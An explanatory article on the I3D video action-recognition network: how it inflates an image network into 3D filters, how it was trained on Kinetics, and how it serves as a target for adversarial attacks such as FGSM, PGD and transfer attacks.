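# The Inflated 3D Convolutional Network (I3D) and Its Use as a Target in Video Adversarial Attacks

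## Video classifiers and adversarial examples

The Inflated 3D Convolutional Network (I3D) is a neural network that assigns a short video clip one label from a fixed list of human actions, a task called action recognition. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) built it by taking a network designed for still images, extending its filters through time, and training the result on Kinetics, a large collection of human-action videos. Researchers have often chosen I3D as the target of adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

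### Video as a block of numbers

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values, for red, green and blue. The three colours are the image's channels, and their values usually run from 0 to 255. A video adds a fourth dimension, the frames. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, write a video's size as N×H×W×C, for frames, height, width and channels. Other papers put the channels first, which matters only when running the code.

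Most video networks take a clip as input, which is a fixed-length sequence of frames. A clip of 16 frames at 112×112 pixels contains 602,112 numbers. A clip of 64 frames at 224×224, the size Carreira and Zisserman used to train I3D, contains about 9.6 million, compared with roughly 150,000 for a single frame of that size. To label a longer video, researchers commonly run the network on several clips from it and average the predictions.

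### 2D and 3D convolution

A convolutional network consists mainly of layers of filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides over the input, and at each position the network multiplies the numbers the filter covers by the corresponding weights and adds up the products. In 2D convolution the filter slides over height and width, while in 3D convolution it also covers several frames and slides over time.

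A toy example shows how a filter that spans several frames can detect the direction of movement. Each frame is a row of two pixels, and a bright dot of value 9 moves from left to right, so frame 1 is [9, 0] and frame 2 is [0, 9]. A 2D filter with weights [2, 1] gives 18 on the first frame and 9 on the second. Playing the video backwards only reverses the order of these responses, so a network that averages over frames gets 13.5 either way and loses the direction of movement. A filter that spans both frames, with weights [1, 0] for the earlier frame and [0, 1] for the later one, gives 9 + 9 = 18 when the video plays forwards and 0 when it plays backwards.

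A 2D filter can also take several frames at once, as though they were extra colour channels. It can then respond to motion, but its output is a single flat image. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* that the time dimension is gone after the first layer. The output of a 3D convolution keeps a time dimension, which the next layer can filter again. A 3×3×3 filter needs 27 weights for each input channel, compared with 9 for a 3×3 filter.

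### Three designs that came before I3D

Before Kinetics, researchers mostly compared video networks on two small datasets. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 actions, about seven seconds long on average (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, *UCF101*, 2012). HMDB-51 has 6,849 videos of 51 actions, taken from films and the web, according to Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page.

The simplest way to classify a video is to run an image network on each frame and average the outputs. Image networks already worked well and were available pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. But averaging discards the order of the frames, and Carreira and Zisserman note that such a model cannot tell someone opening a door from someone closing it. One remedy was to add an LSTM (long short-term memory), a layer that processes the frames' outputs in order and carries a running state, with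 learned gates that control how much of the state to keep. Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, trained this combination on 16-frame clips. On UCF-101, it raised accuracy only slightly, from 67.4% for the same kind of network without the LSTM to 68.2%. *Beyond Short Snippets* (2015) describes a deeper version with five LSTM layers. Carreira and Zisserman suspected that the design itself was limited because the LSTM receives only a high-level summary of each frame, which may already have lost fine movements.

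Tran and colleagues instead used 3D convolution in every convolutional layer. They first trained small networks on UCF-101 with filters covering 1, 3, 5 or 7 frames. The 3-frame filters did best, and the 1-frame filters, which amount to 2D convolution, did clearly worst. Their final network, C3D, has eight convolutional layers of 3×3×3 filters and takes 16-frame clips at 112×112 pixels. They trained it on Sports-1M, a set of 1.1 million sports videos.

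C3D was shallower than the image networks of the time, and its 3D filters seemed to rule out starting from ImageNet weights. This hurt its accuracy on small datasets. Carreira and Zisserman built a close copy of C3D with 79 million parameters, compared with 9 million for their LSTM model. The copy reached 51.6% accuracy on UCF-101 when trained from scratch, while the LSTM model, which started from ImageNet weights, reached 81.0%.

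The two-stream network gets its motion information from optical flow, which a separate algorithm computes before the network runs. Optical flow is an estimate of how far, and in which direction, each point in a frame moves by the next frame, given as two numbers per pixel, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, trained two 2D networks. The spatial stream takes one colour frame, and the temporal stream takes ten consecutive flow fields, stacked as 20 channels. Each stream scores every label, and the scores are merged only at the end.

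On UCF-101, the spatial stream alone reached 73.0% accuracy, the temporal stream 83.7%, and the two combined 88.0%. On the harder HMDB-51, the combined streams reached 59.4%. The temporal stream's lead is striking because it never receives the picture itself. Simonyan and Zisserman also trained a network from scratch on stacks of raw colour frames, but it reached only 56.4% on UCF-101, against 52.3% for a single frame. Motion therefore helped a great deal only when another algorithm had already computed it. I3D later combined 3D filters with this two-stream layout.

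### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers fail far more often on adversarial images than on images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation.

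Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a simple linear model to explain why tiny changes to a classifier's input can have a large effect. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. A 64-frame clip has 64 times as many inputs as one frame, so on this argument the same ε should allow a larger change in the output for video. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the reasoning to carry over, and the attack they derived from it works.

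The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Most of the relevant studies measure it with the L-infinity norm, which limits how much each pixel value can change but lets the attacker change any number of them. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs the network's loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. It also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, which gives, for every pixel value, how the loss would respond to a small increase in that value. Then

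x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here is one step on four invented pixel values with ε = 8.

| Original value | Gradient | Sign | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.0310 | + | 128 |
| 64 | −0.0020 | − | 56 |
| 200 | +0.0004 | + | 208 |
| 250 | +0.0100 | + | 255 (258 is out of range) |

The method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A pixel that barely affects the loss still moves by the full 8, because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, and moving one pixel less does not let the others move more. The method's weakness is that the gradient describes the network only close to the original input, so some of the signs may have flipped by the time every pixel has moved by 8.

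Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method, though most later papers call it I-FGSM. After every step, the method moves any value more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range. If the step size is 2 and the recomputed signs are +, +, −, +, +, +, +, the first pixel goes from 120 to 122, 124, 122, 124, 126, 128, and then 130, which the limit cuts back to 128. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and, for a budget of 8, ten steps. They also warn that neither FGSM nor the iterative version guarantees a wrong answer.

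Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result to the nearest point within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, that is the same cutting back, pixel by pixel. The practical difference is the starting point, which Mądry and colleagues chose at random inside the allowed range. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points on each of several small images and found that the final losses lay close together. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their images were tiny next to a video clip, so the conjecture is on less tested ground there. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark of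 attacks on video classifiers, treat a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps as standard settings for attacks of this kind.

### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD need the network's weights to compute the gradient, which makes them white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and has two main ways to work around this.

In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model (the network under attack) and reads its outputs. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker receives only the top label and its probability, and can make a fixed number of queries. The attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly altered copies of an input and observing how the probability changes. Larger inputs take more queries, which makes video harder to attack this way. Jiang and colleagues put earlier attacks at around 10,000 queries for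 a small image and 100,000 for an ImageNet photograph, and expected video to need about a hundred times more without a more efficient method.

A transfer attack requires no output from the victim model. The attacker crafts the perturbation on a substitute model, whose weights they have, and hopes that it makes the victim misclassify the video too. Many papers, including *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), call the substitute a "surrogate". Perturbations often transfer between networks with different designs or training data, though less reliably than a direct attack works. *VideoPure* (2025) lists successful attacks on video classifiers that used image classifiers as substitutes.

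Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong label, such as breaststroke for a UCF-101 video of front crawl. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, so the attacker perturbs the video to lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one. This is harder because only one wrong label counts.

All of these attacks can produce a new perturbation for each video. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once, that is meant to fool the victim model on most videos the attacker adds it to. Adding it to another video takes almost no computation.

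### Scoring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered videos that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly after the attack. Plinskiy and colleagues define attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of videos that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Suppose a network gets 70 of 100 videos right, and an untargeted attack changes the label on 56 of those 70. The attack success rate is 80%, and robust accuracy is 14% if the other 30 videos stay wrong. Dividing by all 100 videos would instead give a success rate of 56%. Some papers use the names fooling rate or fooling ratio, and the denominator may differ between papers. A targeted attack normally succeeds only if the classifier gives the chosen label, so any other wrong label counts as a failure.

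Researchers use the same victim model to compare different attacks, or run the same attack on different victims to find which classifier fails least often. The victim also stands in for systems that outsiders cannot easily test, such as the content filter on a video site. It has to label clean videos reasonably well, because a video that it already misclassifies provides no information about the attack. High accuracy on clean videos doesn't show that the model is robust, because it is measured only on unaltered inputs. A low attack success rate may mean that the victim is hard to fool or that the attacker stopped after too few steps or queries.

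## Building I3D from an image network

Carreira and Zisserman wanted to use 3D filters, as C3D did, in a deeper network that already worked well on images. They took Inception-v1, an ImageNet classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, and converted it layer by layer. They reasoned that image networks had improved through years of trial and error, and that a converted network would keep the benefit.

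### Inflating the filters

The filters of an image network have a height and a width, and inflation adds a length in time. Most filters are square, so Carreira and Zisserman made them cubic, turning an N×N filter into an N×N×N one. The 7×7 filters in Inception-v1's first layer become 7×7×7 and cover seven frames, and the 3×3 filters become 3×3×3. The network's many 1×1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position, become 1×1×1 and cover only one frame.

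Pooling layers can be inflated in the same way. A pooling layer has no weights. It slides a window over its input and outputs either the largest value in the window (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). The stride is the distance the window moves between positions, and a stride of 2 halves the size of the output.

Inflation alone produces a layout without weights. A researcher can train that layout from random weights, and two of the four checkpoints in DeepMind's *kinetics-i3d*, the public release of the trained models, started that way. The other two started from ImageNet weights. To fit those into the larger filters, Carreira and Zisserman copied each 2D filter N times along the time axis and divided every weight by N:

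W3D[t, a, b] = W2D[a, b] / N, for t = 1, …, N.

This step is called bootstrapping, and the division by N is what makes it work.

### The boring-video fixed point

Carreira and Zisserman use the term "boring video" for a video that repeats one photograph in every frame. Their boring-video fixed point is the requirement that the inflated network respond to such a video exactly as the image network responds to the photograph.

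The proof starts with a single filter. At position (i, j) of an image x, the 2D filter computes

y[i, j] = Σ W2D[a, b] · x[i+a, j+b],

where the sum runs over all the filter's positions a and b. In the boring video every frame equals x, so each of the N time slices of the inflated filter contributes y[i, j] / N. The N slices together give y[i, j], whatever the time t.

The output of the layer is therefore also a boring video, with the image network's output repeated at every time step. The same holds for each later convolution, because the layers in between preserve this repetition. Batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel, uses the same stored numbers at every time step once training is over. The ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, treats each value separately. The maximum or mean of identical values is that same value, and a stride above 1 only drops some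 of the identical time steps. The two networks therefore give the same scores at the last layer.

A 3×3 filter that responds to vertical edges can have the rows [−3, 0, 3], [−6, 0, 6] and [−3, 0, 3]. On a patch whose three rows are all [10, 20, 40], the left column contributes −12 × 10 = −120 and the right column 12 × 40 = 480, so the response is 360. Inflation copies the filter into three slices and divides the weights by 3, so each slice has the rows [−1, 0, 1], [−2, 0, 2] and [−1, 0, 1]. In the boring video, every frame is the same image. Each frame contributes 120, so the three frames together give 360, as before. Without the division the response would be 1,080, and every later layer would receive numbers far outside the range its weights were trained for.

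A newly inflated filter cannot detect the direction of movement because it averages its frames. In the same example, if the edge is present only in the third frame and the other two frames are a uniform grey, the response is 120. It is also 120 if the edge is present only in the first frame. The filter therefore gives the same response to a movement and to its reverse. It can detect direction only after training has made its slices different from one another.

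The fixed point holds whenever the slices add up to the original 2D filter, so averaging is only one way to satisfy it. *Initialization Strategies of Spatio-Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mansimov, Srivastava and Salakhutdinov, 2015) had already set out this condition and compared several ways of meeting it. One puts the whole 2D filter in a single slice and fills the others with zeros. Another, for a three-frame filter, multiplies the 2D filter by 5/3 in one slice and by −1/3 in each of the other two, so that the filter responds to differences between frames from the start of training.

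Mansimov and colleagues inflated only the first two layers of an image network and trained the result on UCF-101. Accuracy was 71.8% for the image network applied to single frames, 72.0% with averaging, 73.3% with zeros and 73.9% with negative slices. The test set had about 3,700 videos, so averaging classified roughly seven more correctly than the image network did. Mansimov and colleagues suspected that identical slices keep the network from learning more than it already extracts from single images, and the slices of the averaged filters they plotted still looked alike after training. Carreira and Zisserman cite this work but used averaging. They had about 25 times as many training videos, which gives the slices much more opportunity to become different.

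### What happens at the ends of a clip

The proof assumes that every frame under the filter is a copy of the image, which is false at the ends of a clip, where the filter extends past the first or last frame. Inflated networks usually handle this with "same" padding, which adds just enough zeros around the input to make the output size equal the input size divided by the stride. If the total padding is odd, the rule in TensorFlow's *Primitive Neural Net (NN) Operations* puts the extra zero at the end. For a 7-frame filter with stride 2 on 64 frames, it adds two frames of zeros before the clip and three after.

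The first of the 32 outputs then covers two padded frames and five real ones, so on a boring video it is 5/7 of the image network's response. The 31st output covers six real frames and the 32nd only four. If the image response is 70, the outputs over time, before batch normalisation, are 50, then 70 twenty-nine times, then 60 and 40. DeepMind rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so a padded frame of zeros is a uniform mid-grey, not black.

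Max pooling doesn't add to the problem, because TensorFlow ignores padded positions when pooling. The zeros around the sides of each frame are harmless too, since the image network pads its photographs the same way and only the padding in time is new.

Each 3×3×3 convolution deeper in the network pads both ends with another time step of zeros and spreads the earlier errors one step further inward. In a 64-frame clip, the errors from the two ends meet before the last layers, so none of the final outputs match the image network's. A 250-frame video has 31 final outputs, and the middle 18 match exactly. Anyone testing an implementation against Inception-v1 should compare those 18, or pad with copies of the first and last frames instead of zeros, which makes all the outputs match.

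The padding also matters when moving the published weights to another framework. PyTorch's built-in convolution pads both sides equally, here with three frames before and three after, so every filter in the first layer would sit one frame earlier than it did in training. A port has to add the uneven padding by hand to reproduce the original.

Experiments on images suggest that zero padding can still affect a network after training. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) pasted small photographs into the top left or bottom right corner of a black image and trained networks to report which corner it was. The networks succeeded because zero padding changes a filter's response near the border. Without that effect, a convolutional network that ends in global pooling should not be able to tell the corners apart, since its filters are the same everywhere. A ResNet-18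 trained from scratch still told them apart when a wider black margin put the photographs 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than any pixel of a 224×224 image is from its nearest border. The test covered space and not time, but a clip's first and last frames are borders of the same kind, so I3D's response to a movement may depend partly on when in the clip it happens. This is one possible reason why some frames are easier to attack than others.

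### Why time shrinks more slowly than space

An image network repeatedly reduces the height and width of its data, so each value in a deep layer depends on a large area of the picture, called its receptive field. Height and width shrink at the same rate because nothing distinguishes them. Time need not shrink at that rate, and the fixed point does not determine the right one, because pooling identical frames over time returns the same values at any rate.

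Carreira and Zisserman write that if the receptive field grows too fast in time, the network mixes edges of different objects before it has detected either object, and if it grows too slowly, the network may miss how the scene develops.

Inception-v1 halves the height and width of its input five times, once in the first convolution and once in each of four max-pooling layers. If the inflated version also halved the number of time steps at each of these layers, each value after the second max-pooling layer would cover 27 frames and 27×27 pixels. At 25 frames per second, 27 frames last just over a second, long enough for a hand or a ball to cross an area that small many times. Carreira and Zisserman instead gave the first two max-pooling layers a 1×3×3 window and a stride of 1 in time, so these layers shrink the picture but not the number of time steps. Each value then covers 11 frames, or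 0.44 seconds, over the same 27×27 pixels. They report only that they found this helpful, and they tie the choice to the frame rate and image size. If a victim model receives frames at a different rate, each value covers a length of time its designers did not choose.

The full I3D network downsamples its input by a factor of 8 in time and 32 in space. If it also downsampled time by 32, a 64-frame clip would shrink to two time steps.

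### From 64 frames to 400 scores

Most of I3D consists of nine Inception modules. Each module feeds its input to four parallel branches and concatenates their outputs along the channel dimension. The first branch applies 1×1×1 filters. The next two use 1×1×1 filters to reduce the number of channels and then apply 3×3×3 filters. The last applies 3×3×3 max pooling and then 1×1×1 filters. In the first module, the branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, for a total of 256. Only the two branches with 3×3×3 filters have weights that span more than one time step.

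The table shows one clip's path through the RGB stream. The sizes come from TensorFlow's *inception_utils.py*, Google's code for I3D and a later variant, and the receptive fields come from Carreira and Zisserman. Sizes are listed as time × height × width × channels, and the stride is 1 unless noted.

| Layer | Output size | Stated receptive field (frames × pixels × pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Input clip | 64×224×224×3 | |
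| 7×7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 32×112×112×64 | |
| 1×3×3 max pooling, stride 2 in space only | 32×56×56×64 | 7×11×11 |
| 1×1×1 convolution | 32×56×56×64 | |
| 3×3×3 convolution | 32×56×56×192 | |
| 1×3×3 max pooling, stride 2 in space only | 32×28×28×192 | 11×27×27 |
| Two Inception modules | 32×28×28×480 | |
| 3×3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 16×14×14×480 | 23×75×75 |
| Five Inception modules | 16×14×14×832 | |
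| 2×2×2 max pooling, stride 2 | 8×7×7×832 | 59×219×219 |
| Two Inception modules | 8×7×7×1024 | |
| 2×7×7 average pooling | 7×1×1×1024 | 99×539×539 |
| 1×1×1 convolution (one filter per label) | 7×1×1×400 | |
| Average over time | 400 | |

The last two stated receptive fields are correct for a network with four Inception modules in the middle group, but the published code has five, which gives slightly larger fields of 67×251×251 and 107×571×571. Either way, the final receptive field is larger than the training clip in every dimension. But each of the seven outputs is centred on a different moment, so in the published code the first cannot depend on the 64th frame and the last cannot depend on the first four frames. The other five can depend on every pixel of all 64 frames.

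Near the end, average pooling merges the 7×7 grid of positions into one and combines each pair of neighbouring time steps, which turns eight steps into seven. The final convolution gives each step a raw score, or logit, for each of the 400 Kinetics labels. The TensorFlow version of the full network averages the logits over time before applying the softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

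Since no layer requires a fixed input length, the same weights work on longer or shorter videos. Carreira and Zisserman trained on 64 frames and tested on whole videos of about 250, so they averaged 31 sets of logits instead of the seven used in training. A 16-frame clip has only two time steps left before the average pooling, which merges them, so the network produces a single set of logits.

### The flow stream

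Carreira and Zisserman kept optical flow as a separate motion input, even though 3D filters can detect motion directly from colour frames, because it improved their results, by about three percentage points on Kinetics. They tentatively suggest that flow helps because of how it is computed. An optical flow algorithm starts from a rough estimate of the movement and refines it many times, until it accounts well for the change between two frames. A convolutional network passes its input through each layer only once and has no comparable way to refine its output.

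I3D has two complete copies of the network, which share no weights. The RGB stream takes colour frames, and the flow stream takes optical flow. DeepMind converted the frames to greyscale, computed the flow with the TV-L1 algorithm, clipped the values to between −20 and 20, and rescaled them to between −1 and 1. Carreira and Zisserman trained the two streams separately, each with its own loss, so neither was trained to correct the other's errors.

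I3D combines its two streams only at test time. The paper describes averaging their predictions, and DeepMind's code adds the two sets of logits with equal weight. Adding and averaging logits always give the same label, although the sum gives more extreme probabilities. Averaging the probabilities after the softmax can give a different label, as in this invented case with three labels.

| | Label A | Label B | Label C | Top label |
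|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB logits | 6 | 4 | 0 | A |
| Flow logits | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Sum of the logits | 6 | 8 | 5 | B |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.36 | A |

Summing the logits makes label B the prediction because both streams give it a fairly high score, but averaging the probabilities does not, because neither stream ranks it first. A study of attacks on the two-stream model has to specify which rule it used.

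The combined logits can be large. In DeepMind's example script, the sum for a UCF-101 video of a cricket shot is 41.8 for "playing cricket" and 21.5 for the runner-up, "hurling". After the softmax, hurling has a probability of about 1.5 in a billion.

### Weights before and after training

The two streams together have 25 million parameters, about a third of the 79 million in the C3D copy. The *i3d-rgb-tf* page in OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks, lists 12.69 million for the RGB stream alone. I3D is much deeper than C3D but smaller, mainly because C3D has two large fully connected layers near its end. These layers have a separate weight for every pair of input and output, and they hold most of C3D's parameters. I3D uses average pooling instead, which has no weights.

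Inflation roughly doubles the number of weights in one stream, from about 6 million to 12.7 million. It triples the weights in the 3×3 filters but adds none to the 1×1 filters. Based on the filter numbers in Google's code, the 3×3×3 filters of one stream hold about 9.9 million weights, and their flat versions would hold 3.3 million. Most of the remaining weights are in the 1×1×1 filters.

Inflation increases computation even more. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017) report in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* that a single stream needs 107.9 billion arithmetic operations to process one 64-frame clip. A gradient-based attack runs the network forwards and backwards at every step, so it repeats this computation many times for each video.

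After training on Kinetics, the slices of the first-layer filters were no longer copies of one another in either stream. Carreira and Zisserman printed all 64 filters from each stream, showing the seven slices of each, beside the original Inception-v1 filters. The RGB stream's filters had changed so much that the originals were no longer recognisable in them. The flow stream's filters stayed closer to the ImageNet originals, which Carreira and Zisserman found curious because the originals were trained on photographs and the flow stream never receives any.

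Xie and colleagues trained an I3D on Kinetics and examined the 3-frame filters above the first layer. In the lower layers, the weights for the frames before and after the middle one were close to zero, so those filters had become nearly flat again. In the higher layers, the weights were spread across all three frames. This is compatible with the pictures of the first layer, whose filters are seven frames long, but it raises the question of how much the early layers need to span time. To test this, they made some layers flat and left others 3D. For the same amount of computation, networks with 3D filters only in the upper layers were more accurate than networks with 3D filters only in the lower ones. A version that kept just the top two layers 3D, with each filter split into a spatial and a temporal part, came within half a percentage point of the full I3D on a 200-label subset of Kinetics,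 using less than half the computation.

They also tested I3D on videos played backwards. On Kinetics, it scored 71.1% in both directions, so its predictions there hardly depend on which way the action runs. A version with only 2D filters scored 67.0%, so the 3D filters do help on Kinetics, but not by detecting direction. The Something-something dataset has separate labels for pushing an object from left to right and from right to left. An I3D trained on it scored 45.8% on normal videos and 15.2% on reversed ones.

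## Training I3D on Kinetics

UCF-101 and HMDB-51 have too few videos to properly train a network as deep as I3D. DeepMind collected Kinetics partly so that researchers could train deep video networks from scratch.

### How DeepMind collected Kinetics-400

The first version of Kinetics, now known as Kinetics-400, has 306,245 clips of 400 human actions, such as shaking hands or mowing a lawn. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) report in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* that each action has at least 400 clips, each about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video. By contrast, UCF-101's clips come from only about 2,500 videos, and seven of the clips show the same person brushing their hair. DeepMind put 246,245 of the Kinetics clips in a training set and kept 50 clips per action for validation and 100 for testing.

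DeepMind's researchers found candidate videos by matching YouTube titles against their list of actions. They ran image classifiers over the frames of each video and cut a ten-second clip around each of the two strongest responses. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched the clips without sound and answered whether they could see a person performing the action. The researchers kept only clips that got a yes from at least three workers, then removed duplicates, such as footage that several people had uploaded.

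Because image classifiers chose the moments, the procedure favours actions that a single frame can reveal. Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2019), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*, acknowledge that it suits actions that continue throughout a clip, such as juggling, but not actions with a beginning and an end, such as getting out of a car. When they extended the dataset, workers accepted 92% of the candidate clips for "busking" and 0.2% of those for "opening letter". This bias may partly explain why I3D did equally well on Kinetics videos played backwards.

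Each clip has only one label, even if it shows two of the listed actions, such as texting and driving. Kay and colleagues therefore prefer top-5 accuracy, which counts a clip as correct if its label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Most papers emphasize top-1 accuracy, which considers only the highest-scoring class, and the accuracies below are top-1.

Some labels also mean nearly the same thing. Kay and colleagues measured a 35% confusion rate between "strumming guitar" and "playing guitar" with a two-stream network. An untargeted attack that changes one label to the other counts as a success, although a viewer might accept either.

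### Later versions and missing clips

DeepMind published only the YouTube link and the start and end times for each Kinetics clip, so researchers who rely on the links can get only the videos that are still online. Carreira and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the videos disappear each year. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, counted the videos that remained in October 2020.

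| Version | Labels | Clips at release | Training clips at release | Training clips left in October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 (2017) | 400 | 306,245 | 246,245 | 220,033 (89%) |
| Kinetics-600 (2018) | 600 | 495,547 | 392,622 | 371,910 (95%) |
| Kinetics-700 (2019) | 700 | 650,317 | 545,317 | 532,370 (98%) |
| Kinetics-700-2020 | 700 | 647,907 | 545,793 | (new release) |

The Kinetics-400 validation set shrank from 20,000 clips to 18,059. Two attack studies that report results on it may therefore have used different videos, so a careful study lists the ones it used. *VideoSEMA* (2026), which describes a recent video classifier, still reports around 240,000 training videos. That figure either describes a saved copy or repeats the original count.

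The Kinetics versions overlap, but they are not exact extensions of one another. Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2018), in *A Short Note about Kinetics-600*, kept 368 of the 400 original labels unchanged and renamed, split or removed the rest. They also moved some Kinetics-400 training clips into the new validation set, so a network trained on Kinetics-400 has already been trained on some of the Kinetics-600 validation clips. They expected this overlap to make almost no difference. For Kinetics-700-2020, Smaira and colleagues kept the 700 labels and added clips to the 123 rarest classes until each had at least 700.

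Many recent projects use Kinetics-710. *LeVJEPA* (2026), a paper on pretraining video networks, defines it as the union of the Kinetics-400, 600 and 700 training sets, without the clips that also appear in validation sets.

I3D's accuracy depends heavily on the version of Kinetics. Trained from scratch on colour frames, it scored 68.4% on the Kinetics-400 test set, 71.7% on Kinetics-600 and 57.3% on Kinetics-700. The 2018 paper attributes the rise from Kinetics-400 to Kinetics-600 partly to the extra training clips and the removal of ambiguous labels. For Kinetics-700, DeepMind's researchers replaced some broad labels with finer ones, for example replacing "picking fruit" with labels such as "picking apples" and "picking blueberries". They also gave the final clean-up to crowd workers, and suspected that the workers had left more mixed labels than the researchers would have.

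### The training recipe

Carreira and Zisserman sampled every video at 25 frames per second and trained on clips of 64 consecutive frames, or 2.56 seconds. They resized each video so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, cropped a 224×224 square at a random position and started the clip at a random frame. They also mirrored some clips left to right, flipping every frame in the clip, and looped videos shorter than 64 frames.

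Carreira and Zisserman trained I3D on 64 GPUs using stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. At each step, stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient of the loss on a small batch of clips and moves the weights against it, while momentum carries part of the previous steps forward. Their paper reports 110,000 steps, but DeepMind's notes on the published checkpoints list 115,000 for the RGB stream and 155,000 for the flow stream. The notes are the better guide for reproducing the checkpoints, and they also specify 50% dropout (randomly switching off half the values in a layer during training) and a weight decay of 10⁻⁷.

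The notes give a batch size of 6. If that is the number of clips per GPU, each step used 384 clips, and the RGB stream went through the training set about 180 times, usually with a different 64-frame window of each video on each pass. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 97,000 steps, 0.01 until step 108,000 and 0.001 after that. The flow stream had not finished learning after 115,000 steps, so DeepMind raised the rate to 0.1 again and trained for another 40,000 steps.

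At test time, Carreira and Zisserman used only the central 224×224 square of each frame. They averaged the predictions over the whole video, so their accuracies are higher than I3D would get from one short clip. Chen, Panda and colleagues (2020) found in *Deep Analysis of CNN-based Spatio-temporal Representations for Action Recognition* that averaging over ten clips raised the accuracy of networks that take consecutive frames by 6% to 15% on a half-size version of Kinetics.

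### Why the RGB stream has two accuracies

I3D's RGB stream has an accuracy of 71.1% on the Kinetics-400 test set and 72.1% on the validation set, and papers cite either figure. *Non-local Neural Networks* (2017) lists both, along with 74.2% (test) and 75.7% (validation) for the two streams together.

DeepMind reported test accuracy but kept the test labels private until August 2018. Until then, other researchers had to submit predictions to an evaluation server, so they mostly used the validation set, and Carreira gave some of them I3D's validation results. Neither set is always easier. Without ImageNet weights, the RGB stream scored 67.5% on validation and 68.4% on test.

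The difference between I3D's published validation and test accuracies can distort comparisons. Chen and colleagues retrained the original I3D design, reached 73.1% and described this as 2% better than the published result. That is the gain over the published test accuracy, but if they measured on the validation set, the gain over the published validation accuracy was only one point.

Starting from ImageNet weights helped both streams, according to DeepMind's test results.

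| Test accuracy on Kinetics-400 | Kinetics only | ImageNet, then Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| RGB stream | 68.4% | 71.1% |
| Flow stream | 61.5% | 63.4% |
| Both streams | 71.6% | 74.2% |

### Five networks compared

Carreira and Zisserman compared I3D with four older designs: the LSTM model, the C3D copy, the two-stream network, and 3D-Fused, their name for a two-stream network that merges its streams with a 3D convolution near the end. They first ran the comparison on miniKinetics, an early subset of Kinetics with 213 labels and 120,000 clips.

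| Network | Input during training | Accuracy on miniKinetics |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 25 frames over 5 seconds | 69.9% |
| C3D copy | 16 frames over 0.64 seconds | 60.0% |
| Two-stream | 1 frame and 10 flow fields over 0.4 seconds | 72.9% |
| 3D-Fused | 5 frames and 50 flow fields over 2 seconds | 74.0% |
| Two-stream I3D | 64 frames and 64 flow fields over 2.56 seconds | 78.7% |

On the full Kinetics-400 test set, two-stream I3D reached 74.2%, against 65.6% for the older two-stream network.

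Four of the five networks start from the same ImageNet-trained Inception-v1, so I3D's lead over the other three cannot come from a better image network. The fifth, a reimplementation of C3D, differs from I3D in almost every respect, including its depth, input size and random starting weights, so comparing the two gives little evidence about the effect of any one difference.

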